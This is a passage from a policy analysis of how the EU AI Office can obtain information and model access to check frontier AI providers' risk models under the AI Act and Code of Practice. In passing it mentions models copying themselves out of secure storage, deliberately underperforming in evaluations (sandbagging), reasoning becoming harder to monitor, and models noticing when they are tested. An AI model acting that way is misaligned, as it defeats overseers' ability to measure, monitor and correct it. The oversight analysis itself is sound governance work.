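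Other items in the report partly make up for this. The provider must explain its assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into AI systems, and how uncertain those assumptions are. It must give and justify its estimates of each risk, and compare the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities with the risk when safeguards are in place. In the invented example with a success rate of 8%, the expected loss was €240 million if all 100 groups used the model and €170 million if safeguards kept half of them from using it. The provider would report both figures, and the AI Office would see that the safeguards reduce the expected loss by €70 million.

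The reasons for proceeding must include the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. These conditions are easier to state with a quantitative risk model than with a rating such as "moderate". At a success rate of 6%, each group with access to the model causes an expected €1.8 million of damage a year. Leaving the safety margin aside, a provider with a ceiling of €200 million would have to reconsider if more than 111 groups were using its model.

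Under a recital to the chapter, the level of detail the AI Office can expect is also proportionate to the systemic risk. Small and medium-sized companies may shorten their reports as far as their capacity requires. The Code permits providers to redact a Model Report only where national security laws require them to.

### Deadlines and permitted delays

The table gives the deadlines for the Framework and the Model Report. "Release" here means placing the model on the EU market.

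| Document | Deadline |
|---|---|
| First Framework | Confirmed within 4 weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least 2 weeks before release; access for the AI Office within 5 business days of confirmation |
| Framework update | Within 5 business days of confirmation |
| Model Report | By release |
| Model Report, if delayed | Up to 15 business days later, with an interim report sent without delay |
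| Model Report update | Within 5 business days of confirmation; the same delay of up to 15 business days is possible |
| Periodic update for the provider's most capable models | At least every 6 months, with exceptions |

Suppose a company without a Framework learns on 1 March 2027 that a training run will pass the compute threshold. It must notify the Commission by 15 March, confirm a Framework by 12 April and give the AI Office access to it by 19 April. If the company releases the model on 1 September, the Model Report is due that day, or on 22 September with the full delay.

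In this example, the AI Office therefore has months to study the company's general methods, but may not receive the risk model until the day of release. The Code does not require the provider to wait for comments or approval. A provider may submit its report early, but otherwise any review of the risk model starts when the public can already use the product.

Delaying the full report pushes the review back further. The interim report must give the reasons for proceeding and the changes in the risk landscape, but it need not include the documentation of risks and safeguards, where the results of risk modelling belong. For three weeks after release, the AI Office may therefore have the provider's argument that the risk is acceptable without the analysis behind it. A provider may use the delay only if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith, and the chapter does not explain how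 the AI Office decides this.

The provider must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification for accepting the risks. This may happen when the model gains new tools, when people use it differently, or when a serious incident or near miss involves it or a similar model. Researchers may also develop better tests or show that the old ones were misleading. If a deliberate change to the model makes an update necessary, the provider must complete the new assessment and the updated report before putting the changed version on the market. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete them.

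The six-monthly update is due even without such a trigger. A provider can skip it if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, or if it will release a more capable model in less than a month. It can also skip the update if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every systemic risk the provider has identified.

### Models that are similarly safe or safer

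A provider has fewer duties for a model that is no riskier than one already assessed, which Appendix 2 calls a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have completed the full assessment, with a Model Report delivered to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code was published on 10 July 2025. The provider must know enough about the reference model's design, abilities and safeguards, and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

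The new model must then meet three conditions for the risk in question. First, the provider must foresee no materially different risk scenario. Second, the model must score no higher on short benchmarks of general and risk-specific abilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. Third, the provider must know of no other difference that could materially raise the risk. The provider must also allow a wide enough safety margin for errors in the comparison.

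A new flagship model will rarely qualify, since it will usually outperform its predecessor. The rule is more useful for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. If a model qualifies, the provider does not have to bring in external evaluators for the risk in question, before or after release, or publish a summary of the Model Report. It must still send the full report to the AI Office and show in it that both models meet the conditions.

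The comparison has two weak points. First, a model from before 10 July 2025 can serve as the reference although the AI Office has never received a risk model for it. The provider could then be comparing its new model with one whose risks it never analysed to the Code's standard. Second, small increases in risk could add up, because a new model can become the reference for the next one once it has completed the assessment and the AI Office has its report. Appendix 2 doesn't limit how many times this can happen, though a provider that noticed a material rise in risk along the way could no longer rely on the rule. If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or carry out the parts of the assessment it skipped.

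### Records that stay with the provider

Commitment 10 requires the provider to keep detailed, up-to-date descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, the evaluations and the safety measures. The provider must retain these for at least ten years after release. The general technical documentation under the Code's Transparency chapter also goes to the AI Office only on request, according to Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial website that reproduces the Code.

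The provider must also keep track of the key decisions in its risk assessment and its reasons for choosing particular methods, though it need not compile this information until it receives a request. These reasons matter for risk modelling because the provider chooses its own method, and a Model Report can present the results without explaining why the provider preferred that method to the alternatives. The AI Office can ask for an explanation, but if the provider kept poor notes, it may receive one written long after the choice was made.

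### Reports of serious incidents

Commitment 9 turns the Act's duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay" into fixed periods. They begin when the provider becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be well after the incident itself. Except in exceptional circumstances, the first report is due within:

- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
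- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's parameters or a model copying itself out of secure storage;
- 10 days for a person's death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights.

A provider must report an incident if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model contributed, directly or indirectly, even if it has no proof. If criminals used a model to shut down a hospital's computers and a patient died, the provider would have five days to report the breach and ten to report the death.

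The first report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model's role and the provider's response. Until the incident is resolved, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days after that and must analyse the root cause, including the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguards that failed. The provider must keep its records for at least five years. Under a recital to the chapter, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

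These reports can help the AI Office check a risk model because they describe a path to harm that somebody took. If the provider's scenarios omit that path, or rate one of its steps as nearly impossible, the risk model needs correcting. Near misses would be useful for the same reason and are probably more common. But the provider has to report them only if they are part of a pattern connected with a serious incident, or if they undermine the reasoning in the Model Report, in which case it reports them by updating that document.

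The Act is also not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before a provider has to report it, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026). The article reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on an incident that the AI Office knew about.

### What the public can read

The public sees much less than the AI Office. Under Measure 10.2, a provider publishes summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. A summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards, but the measure does not mention risk models. Commitment 9 does not require providers to publish incident reports. METR compared the Code's third draft with the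 final text and noted that the drafters had reduced the public transparency requirements and added detail to the Model Reports.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the public summary of the company's Framework under the Code and its framework under California's law on frontier AI. OpenAI (2026) announced the document on 28 May 2026, saying that it explains how the company's practices align with new legal requirements. The document names OpenAI Ireland Limited as the provider responsible for complying with the Code.

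OpenAI defines systemic risk as including a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It has three tiers each for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and for loss of control. At the highest cyber tier, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. At the middle CBRN tier, a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI compared each model with the latest AI tools instead, a series of small improvements could add up to a large one without any single model appearing to help much.

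OpenAI says it develops risk scenarios and estimates the probability and severity of harm for these three areas, but the summary includes no worked scenario and none of the estimates. It also omits forecasts of when future models will reach higher tiers, although a full Framework must include them. Readers can see which abilities worry OpenAI but can't check how it gets from a test result to an expected harm.

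The gap on harmful manipulation is more serious. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, gives no tiers, and argues that monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing beforehand. This argument has some merit because influence campaigns depend heavily on how people use a model, but the Code requires measurable tiers for all four specified risks and an estimate for each. If the unredacted Framework has the same gap, OpenAI meets neither requirement.

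OpenAI's wording on periodic updates is also looser than the Code's. It promises to "determine whether to update" the Model Report every six months, and considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. The Code allows this exemption only if the model's propensities and affordances have not changed either. A model that became more deceptive without becoming more capable would need a new report under the Code, but not necessarily under OpenAI's six-monthly rule. OpenAI separately promises an update if it has reason to believe that the basis for accepting the risks no longer holds.

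OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), a general statement on its compliance, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The statement cites the company's testing before release, its governance frameworks and its system cards, the documents it publishes about major new models. The statement gives no scenario or estimate for any systemic risk.

Anthropic has said that the Frameworks required by the Code build on its Responsible Scaling Policy, whose first version dates from September 2023. Anthropic lists that policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework on its Transparency Hub, which it updated in July 2026.

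The Midas Project, a watchdog group, says OpenAI has not published risk assessments it promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The complaint concerns Californian law, and OpenAI may have given the AI Office assessments it has not made public.

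## What information and model access can the AI Office compel?

The Code leaves many of the records behind a risk model with the provider. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand these records under Article 91 of the AI Act and access to the model itself under Article 92. Both articles also cover providers that have not signed the Code, such as Meta.

### Requests for information

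Under the wording in force since 27 July 2026, given on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may request the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, or "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The power to request additional information matters more for risk models, because much of what a reviewer would want may never have been in a formal document. Examples are the spreadsheet behind an estimate, the notes from an expert workshop, or an explanation of why the provider rejected another method.

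The requirement that information be necessary for assessing compliance rules out requests made purely for research or policy work. This limit is weak for models with systemic risk, because almost anything about how a provider assessed and mitigated the risks is relevant to its compliance with Article 55. A provider would have a better chance of resisting a request by arguing that it is too broad, for instance if the Commission asked for every email its safety team had ever sent.

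A request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider may reply through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they send.

The Act sets no standard deadline for replies. The European Commission sets a time limit for each case under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which lays down the procedure for model evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. The provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the limit expires. A reply doesn't count as received if the Commission can't open the file. The regulation also provides for real-time or near real-time information through an API, an interface that lets programs exchange data. In principle, the AI Office could receive a continuing feed of data, such as figures on detected misuse,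 as well as documents.

Before the Commission sends a request, the AI Office may choose to start a structured dialogue with the provider. The Act doesn't prescribe how this dialogue should run. It can help the AI Office find out which records exist and ask for the right ones, but it also gives the provider advance notice. The fines for misleading answers in Article 91 relate to formal requests, so a provider has less to fear from being vague in a dialogue. But providers also have a general duty to cooperate with the Commission, and the Future of Life Institute considers it highly plausible that breaching that duty could lead to a fine.

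### Requests and alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission appointed the 60 members of the scientific panel on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The panel can't demand information from a provider directly, but it can ask the Commission to do so. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, needs the support of at least a third of the panel, or 20 members. The rapporteur must also show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary.

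Once it has a complete request, the AI Office has two weeks to decide and must give reasons if it refuses. If it agrees and the Commission obtains the information, only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task may read it, so most of the members who supported the request will not see it. Those with access may read it only for a limited time and through a secure system.

The panel's stronger tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts, give the panel's reasons and name a contact point at the provider. The panel doesn't need proof, and it can use information it has gathered itself. Issuing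 an alert requires a simple majority, or 31 of the 60 members.

The AI Office again has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to either launch a measure, such as a request for information or an evaluation, or close the alert. Before launching a measure, it must inform the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The European Commission's rules for the panel do not expressly require the AI Office to give reasons for closing an alert, although they do require reasons for refusing a request for information.

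The Future of Life Institute argues that the short deadline makes alerts particularly useful for enforcement. This is true of the first step, the decision to act, but the deadline doesn't cover anything after that. The AI Office could meet it by starting the process of requesting information, and the provider might take far longer than two weeks to answer.

### Two grounds for an evaluation

Under Article 92, the AI Office can have the model itself tested. The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists two grounds. The first is to assess a provider's compliance when the information gathered under Article 91 is "insufficient". This ground applies to any general-purpose model, but the AI Office has to request documents first. The Act doesn't define "insufficient". It clearly covers an evasive answer, and it should also cover a full and honest answer that doesn't settle whether the provider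 complies, because no document can establish how a model will respond to a new kind of attack.

The second ground is to investigate systemic risks at Union level, and it applies only to models with systemic risk. The AI Office doesn't need to request information first. Under the article, such an investigation may follow "in particular" a qualified alert, so an alert is a typical reason but not a precondition. If a newly released model appeared dangerous, the AI Office could go straight to testing it.

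The AI Office must consult the AI Board before conducting an evaluation on either ground. It doesn't need the Board's approval, and the article sets no deadline for the Board's opinion. The Commission may also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A later section covers their selection.

The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue at this stage too. Article 92 is more specific than Article 91 about what the dialogue covers, including the provider's internal testing, its safeguards against systemic risks, and its other procedures for mitigating them. The AI Office could use the dialogue to avoid repeating a sound test or to decide which test to repeat. The formal request for access must state its purpose and reasons, a deadline, and the fines for refusing.

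### How far access to the model can go

Article 92 allows access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It doesn't mention a model's weights, the numerical parameters it learns in training, so providers could have argued for months over what the phrase covered.

Article 2 of the European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 settles much of this. When the Commission adopts a decision requesting access, it must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions, including the time limit. It may also set minimum requirements for speed and capacity, which matter because an evaluation can involve many thousands of test runs. The access may include:

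- APIs, through which evaluators can send the model inputs and study its outputs, much as a business customer would;
- source code, which could show how the provider's software filters requests or connects the model to tools;
- weights, which would let evaluators examine the model's internal workings or train it further to see what it can do;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while interacting with the model;
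- internal access, up to and beyond "all levels of access granted to employees".

The provider must make sure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's use of the model, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Otherwise, the provider might work out from the evaluators' prompts what they were looking for and adapt the model before they finished.

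Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* counts the AI Office's powers over documents, evaluations and fines "among the most far-reaching" that any government has claimed over frontier AI. The main legal limit is that access must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. To test whether the public version of a model answers questions about nerve agents, the AI Office would normally need only an API and would find it hard to justify demanding the weights. It would have a much stronger case for deeper access if it suspected that a model was deliberately underperforming in tests.

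Neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions searching a company's premises. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus dealt with remote and on-site inspections, but in connection with the AI Office's supervision of AI systems. For models, the AI Office depends on the provider to hand over files and give access, under threat of a fine.

### From the draft to the final text

The Commission published a draft of the implementing regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) quotes much of the draft, and Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* summarises the rest of the draft's article on access. The Future of Life Institute submitted a detailed response by its head of European policy. According to the institute's *Evaluations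 and Proceedings Implementing Act* page, the final regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the Commission's powers began.

*Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) supports the broad access and the rule on logging. It cites METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model as evidence that outsiders need more than an API. METR had warned that it lacked information important for interpreting the results and that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging". Uuk also makes seven recommendations, three of which concern how the AI Office evaluates a model and what it publishes afterwards.

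| Subject | Draft, March 2026 | Uuk's position, April 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access at employee level | Included | Supported | Included |
| Logging of the Commission's access | Provider may have to "disable and remove" it | Supported | Provider may have to "disable" it |
| Speed of access | "Timely and effective" | No recommendation | Without undue delay and within a set time limit |
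| Versions without safeguards | No explicit mention | Make access to them explicit | No explicit mention |
| Length of the evaluation | Left to the Commission | Match it to the model's complexity and risk | Left to the Commission |
| Publication of findings | No provision | Require redacted summaries | No provision |

The Commission kept the powers that Uuk supported and adopted none of these three recommendations. The omission of versions without safeguards probably matters least, because the list of access types is open-ended and employee-level access should cover such a version if the provider's own staff test one. If no such version exists, the regulation doesn't clearly oblige the provider to create one, though evaluators with the weights could try to remove the safeguards through further training.

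The time limit in an access decision is the deadline for the provider to give access to the model. The regulation sets no minimum period for testing after that, so the Commission can take as long as it likes, but it could also end an evaluation of a very capable model after a week. Because it has no duty to publish the findings, outsiders might never learn how short the evaluation was.

Industry groups had the opposite worry. PPC Land reports that AI & Partners, a Dutch business association, objected to the clause on employees because the standard would vary between providers. It proposed instead that access be "necessary and proportionate to the evaluation objectives". BSA, a software industry association, also stressed proportionality, as well as confidentiality. The final text kept the clause but also requires access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, which is close to AI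 & Partners' wording.

AI & Partners also complained that providers couldn't contest the terms of access before having to comply. The final regulation lets them ask for more time but creates no special procedure for objections. A provider can challenge a Commission decision in the EU courts, though under general EU law it must comply in the meantime unless a court suspends the decision.

### Complaints, national authorities and whistleblowers

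The AI Office can only ask about a problem it has some reason to suspect. The European Commission's *Recital 162* page says the Office can investigate on its own initiative, after monitoring a provider, or at the request of national market surveillance authorities, which supervise most AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 75* page, an authority that can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model may ask the AI Office for help, and the Office must then supply, within 30 days, whatever information it considers relevant.

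Members of the public have no direct way to complain about a risk model. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts complaints from any person or organisation, but only about AI systems under the AI Office's exclusive competence. It expressly excludes infringements of Articles 53 to 55. The Future of Life Institute suggests complaining to a national authority instead, which could then ask the Commission to use its powers. Article 85 lets anyone complain to a national authority and doesn't clearly exclude infringements by model providers, though the institute acknowledges that this reading needs confirmation in practice.

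Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, known as downstream providers, have a right under Article 89 to complain about that model's provider. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers all the duties in Articles 53 to 55, including the assessment of systemic risks. The company must identify itself, explain why it qualifies, give reasons for its complaint and provide enough information for the Commission to assess it.

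This last requirement may deter the companies with the most to report. Uuk warned that a model's provider could retaliate by worsening access, raising prices or ending the service, and recommended that the regulation treat a complainant's identity as confidential by default. The final text has no such rule, although it protects confidential information in general. The Commission promises to handle complaints confidentially, but PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* (2026) points out that the party complained about can get access to the file when exercising its rights of defence. A downstream provider may notice that a safeguard fails in its own product, but it doesn't receive the Model Report, so it will rarely know what the model's provider assumed about that safeguard.

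In late November 2025, the AI Office launched a whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to a provider, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* to submit documents anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. An employee could report, for example, that managers had removed an alarming scenario from a risk model before sending the results to the AI Office, which would then know which earlier draft to request.

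The EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected AI Act whistleblowers from retaliation since 2 August 2026 (Creatives Unite, *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*, 2025). The directive works through member states' national laws, so it is uncertain how much it helps staff in California, where several of the largest providers have their headquarters. Anonymity may protect them better.

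### From a question to a test on the model

The invented ransomware example can show how these powers might be used together. The provider estimates an expected loss of €170 million a year, below its ceiling of €200 million. This assumes that safeguards keep 50 of the 100 criminal groups from using the model. Without the safety margin, the estimate stays below the ceiling only if the safeguards stop at least 29 groups. If they stop 20, the expected loss is €212 million.

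Suppose the Model Report shows that the figure of 50 comes from a test in which ten people spent a day trying to get round the safeguards, and five failed. A professional gang would have more time. The AI Office could raise this in a structured dialogue, and the provider might resolve the doubt by describing a longer test with a similar result.

If the provider's answer were vague, the Commission could send a request under Article 91. It might ask for the testers' qualifications and instructions, the full results, and any internal estimates that differed from the one in the report. The reply might show that nobody had tested the safeguards for longer than a day. The AI Office could then question whether the testing had matched the abilities of the attackers in the provider's own scenario, as the Code requires. It could do this without access to the model, but it still wouldn't know how well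 the safeguards work.

To find out, the AI Office would consult the AI Board and start an evaluation. It could rely on the first ground, because the documents had left the question open, or on the second, because the provider might have underestimated a systemic risk. The evaluators would need access to the public version of the model for long enough to imitate a determined gang. They would also want a version without safeguards, to check whether getting past the safeguards gives someone the model's full hacking ability.

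Many safeguards depend on logging, since a provider can't detect suspicious accounts if it doesn't record their activity. If the Commission had all logging switched off in this case, the safeguards would seem weaker than they are. It could instead leave automated misuse detection running and have the provider turn off only the other logging of the evaluators' work.

If the evaluators got past the safeguards in eight attempts out of ten, the provider would find it hard to defend its assumption that the safeguards stop half of the criminal groups. The result wouldn't give the AI Office a replacement figure, because some groups are less skilled than the evaluators and others may never try. No test on the model could show whether 100 is the right number of groups. The AI Office can only demand the provider's sources and reasoning for that kind of assumption, and judge them against other evidence.

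## How can the AI Office tell whether a risk model is sound?

The AI Office does not appear to have published a procedure for reviewing Model Reports or a scheme for scoring the risk models in them. It may have internal instructions, since it has received information from providers for more than a year, but outsiders can't see them. The public material a reviewer can start from is the Code, a little official guidance, and a growing literature on how companies assess the risks of their own models.

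### What the AI Office has published

In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's in-house science service, released six external studies on how to identify and classify general-purpose models and assess their compute, capabilities and risks. The studies are groundwork and don't commit the AI Office to a method. The AI Office has also answered frequently asked questions from webinars and consultations, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The answers cover how to apply the provisions, not how to grade a risk assessment.

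In the European Commission's call for tenders *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, the AI Office sought contractors to hold risk modelling workshops with it on each of the Code's four specified risks and on "sociotechnical risks". The workshops should produce a risk model, scenarios and thresholds for each risk. The contractors also develop evaluation tools that the Commission keeps private.

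The AI Office should therefore have its own risk models. If its model of cyber offence includes a pathway that a provider has left out, or gives a step a 50% probability where the provider gives it 5%, a reviewer knows what to ask about. The difference doesn't show who is right, because both sides may be relying on expert judgement.

Test questions are worth keeping secret because developers could train their models on them. The case for keeping review criteria secret is weaker, since a provider that knows it must justify every omitted scenario will probably think harder about what it leaves out. Publishing thresholds is riskier, because a provider could aim to come in just below them.

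### How to read the Code's general terms

Many of the Code's requirements for risk modelling depend on the meaning of words such as "appropriate", "adequate" and "state-of-the-art". The recitals to the Safety and Security chapter, which Zacherl's *Code of Practice* website reproduces, narrow that meaning somewhat.

The recitals call for a purposive reading, focused on assessing and mitigating systemic risk. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the modelling helps anyone understand or reduce the risk, as well as checking that the report has the right headings. The recitals also invoke the precautionary principle for risks on which scientific data are missing or poor, so a provider can't treat a lack of data as evidence of safety. When identifying risks, the provider should extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research.

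Another recital extends the assessment, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, to the software around the model and the computing power available when it runs. Testing the model alone is not enough if customers will connect it to a browser and let it work for hours. Under a further recital, if a provider can demonstrate equal or better safety by more efficient means, its approach should count as an advance in the state of the art, and a reviewer can't reject it for being unfamiliar.

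A reviewer can check whether the scenarios are complete, whether each test is relevant to a step in a pathway, where the estimates come from, and whether the safety margin covers the uncertainty.

### Finding missing scenarios

A reviewer can search a list of scenarios for gaps, though nobody can prove that the list is complete. One way is to repeat the selection, combining types of attacker, target and method as Murray, Quarks and colleagues did. A provider that distinguished five types of attacker, four of target and three of method would have 60 combinations, and might develop only four of them. The reviewer needs the provider's reasons for leaving out the other 56, but not a full model of each. If the provider left out an attack because it is rare, the reviewer may be able to check that against incident records. If the provider left it out because another scenario already covers it, the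 two should involve similar attacker skills, defences and damage.

Working backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree, also helps. A provider that starts with its test results will tend to describe harms related to what it tested. A reviewer who starts with a regional power cut and lists the ways someone could cause one may find an untested step that the model could assist with.

The AI Office can also compare providers, because signatories send it Model Reports that competitors never see. If three companies model the theft of passwords by AI agents and a fourth does not, the fourth should be able to explain why. The AI Office would have to ask for that explanation without disclosing the other companies' secrets. Comparison won't reveal a scenario that every provider has missed, which could well happen when they all read the same research and hire from the same small group of specialists.

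Omitting one scenario can change whether the expected loss exceeds the ceiling. In the invented cyber example with a success rate of 6%, including a scenario in which the AI model attracts 20 new criminal groups would raise the expected loss from €180 million to €216 million, above the ceiling of €200 million.

### Whether the tests bear on the pathway

A Model Report can contain hundreds of test results and still leave most of a pathway untested. To check for this, the reviewer can list the steps of a scenario and put beside each one the test that informs it. If a step has no test, its estimate depends on judgement or outside data, and the provider should make that clear. The list may also show that some tests don't inform any step.

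Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, did something similar for public benchmarks, using the Code's list of capabilities and propensities instead of the steps of an attack. They searched the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google for the benchmarks the companies used. They set aside tests of coding accuracy and mathematics, which they considered less relevant to safety, and kept five of the rest. They also added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of 2,500 expert-written questions, to see whether it would match the regulators' concerns better.

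The six benchmarks had 194,955 questions in total. Almost nine-tenths came from MMLU, which tests knowledge of 57 subjects, and BBQ, which tests for social bias. A language model sorted the questions into 13 capabilities and 9 propensities, one fewer of each than in the final Code. Human experts annotated a sample of 597 questions to validate the sorting.

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate, and 31.2% unreliable performance. That leaves about 7% for everything else, including weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or carry out AI research autonomously. Prandi and colleagues concluded that public benchmarks alone are not sufficient evidence for the risk assessment that the rules require.

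The figures support that conclusion, but they are weaker evidence of what developers were testing in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported using specialist tests from SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological threats, but the six benchmarks did not include these tests. Written questions were also unlikely to cover self-replication, because a tester has to let a model act to find out whether it can copy itself. And counting questions ignores how much each one reveals. A trial in which novices attempt laboratory work with a model's help may be more informative than a thousand written questions about viruses.

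The study is now out of date in another respect, because the AI Office is acquiring tests designed for the Code's risks. In February, SecureBio (2026) announced that the Office had chosen it to develop evaluations of biological threats. As the tests improve, more depends on how a provider interprets the results.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal in a capability test could mean that the model was unable or unwilling to do the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes. Suppose a model completes 30 tasks out of 100, fails 30 and refuses 40. Its score is 30% if refusals count as failures, 50% if the tester leaves them out, and 70% under OpenAI's rule.

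OpenAI's rule is a cautious way to judge whether a model might be dangerous, because it risks overstating the model's abilities. It can be less cautious when comparing two models. If the older model refused often, its score would be inflated, and a more capable successor that refused less might seem no better. Under the Code, a model may need less scrutiny if it scores no higher than an earlier one, so a reviewer should look at the refusals separately. As Martino Lena points out, the choice is about which error to prefer, and nothing in the system card distinguishes it from a technical detail.

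### Where the estimates come from

Every figure in a risk model comes from records, a test or somebody's judgement, and the reviewer needs to know which. If it comes from judgement, it helps to know who the experts were, whether they had an interest in the result, how much they disagreed, and whether the provider kept the disagreement or reported only an average. These details can affect the result more than the rest of the calculation, as the gap between human and simulated experts' estimates in Murray, Quarks and colleagues' ransomware model showed.

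Multiplying failure probabilities can give the wrong result even when each figure is sound, because it assumes the failures are independent. If two filters each stop 90% of dangerous requests and fail independently, 1% of the requests get through both. If the same disguises work on both filters, 10% get through. A provider that reports 1% should have tested the filters together, because separate tests don't show whether both miss the same requests.

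A reviewer can't investigate every figure equally closely, so it helps to know which assumptions could change the decision to release the model. The provider or the AI Office can find them by varying one assumption at a time within its plausible range. For example, if the risk stays acceptable with anywhere from 50 to 200 criminal groups, uncertainty about the true number hardly matters, but if the decision changes at 110, the estimate of how many groups there are deserves most of the reviewer's attention.

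Providers should also learn from their past estimates. The Code requires the safety margin to account for uncertainties, including the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The AI Office can compare the forecasts in a company's Framework with the dates its models reached the higher tiers. If a company has twice forecast that a capability would take two years and then reached it within one, it should correct for this in its third forecast.

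This works much less well for catastrophes. An event with a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year has a 99% chance of not happening in ten years. If the true probability is twenty times higher, that chance is still about 82%. Ten years without the event would therefore do little to show which estimate was right. A provider can gather evidence sooner on the earlier steps of the pathway, such as how often people get round the safeguards or use the model to find vulnerabilities.

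### Whether the safety margin is wide enough

The provider chooses its own safety margin, but the reviewer can compare it with the errors the provider already knows about. In Murray, Quarks and colleagues' ransomware scenario, the 95th-percentile loss was more than 16 times the most likely loss. A margin of 25% would cover very little of that uncertainty.

Most providers will express the margin in terms of capability, because the Code defines risk tiers that way. Suppose a model reaches a tier when it solves 50% of a set of tasks, and the company strengthens its safeguards at 40%. If outside testers usually score 15 percentage points higher with the company's models than its own staff do, a margin of 10 points is too small, even without allowing for later improvements.

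The Astra system card contains a claim that is harder to check. By Martino Lena's account, OpenAI reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, relying on the model's alignment (its disposition to act as its developers intend) as the main safeguard, and said it would not accept a further loss of monitorability. A company can test a monitoring system by planting bad behaviour and checking whether the system catches it. Testing whether a model is well disposed is much harder, particularly if the model can tell when someone is testing it.

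The Code's margin must reflect uncertainty about safeguards, so the AI Office would have reason to ask OpenAI how the margin for loss of control had changed from earlier models to Astra. Better measurement would help answer that question, but it wouldn't settle how much loss of monitorability is acceptable. Martino Lena regards that as a judgement that scientific progress can't replace.

### Comparing assessments of biological risk

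The most detailed proposals for making such reviews easier concern biological risk. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* in October 2026. The paper argues that the current requirements give providers considerable discretion over how they evaluate, document and communicate these risks. It identifies three obstacles to oversight.

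First, evaluations are hard to compare because providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. The choice of baseline alone can make a large difference. Suppose that 10% of novices complete a laboratory task with only the internet, 20% with last year's AI model and 25% with the new one. From the same data, one provider could report that the new model multiplies success by 2.5 compared with the internet alone, and another could report a factor of 1.25 compared with last year's model.

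The second obstacle is that providers have mostly evaluated the standard public version of a model. Other forms of access, such as trusted access programmes for selected users, get less consistent attention, although they may change the risk considerably. If biologists can use a version with fewer restrictions, a dishonest biologist or someone with a stolen account could misuse it, and a test of the public version would not cover either scenario.

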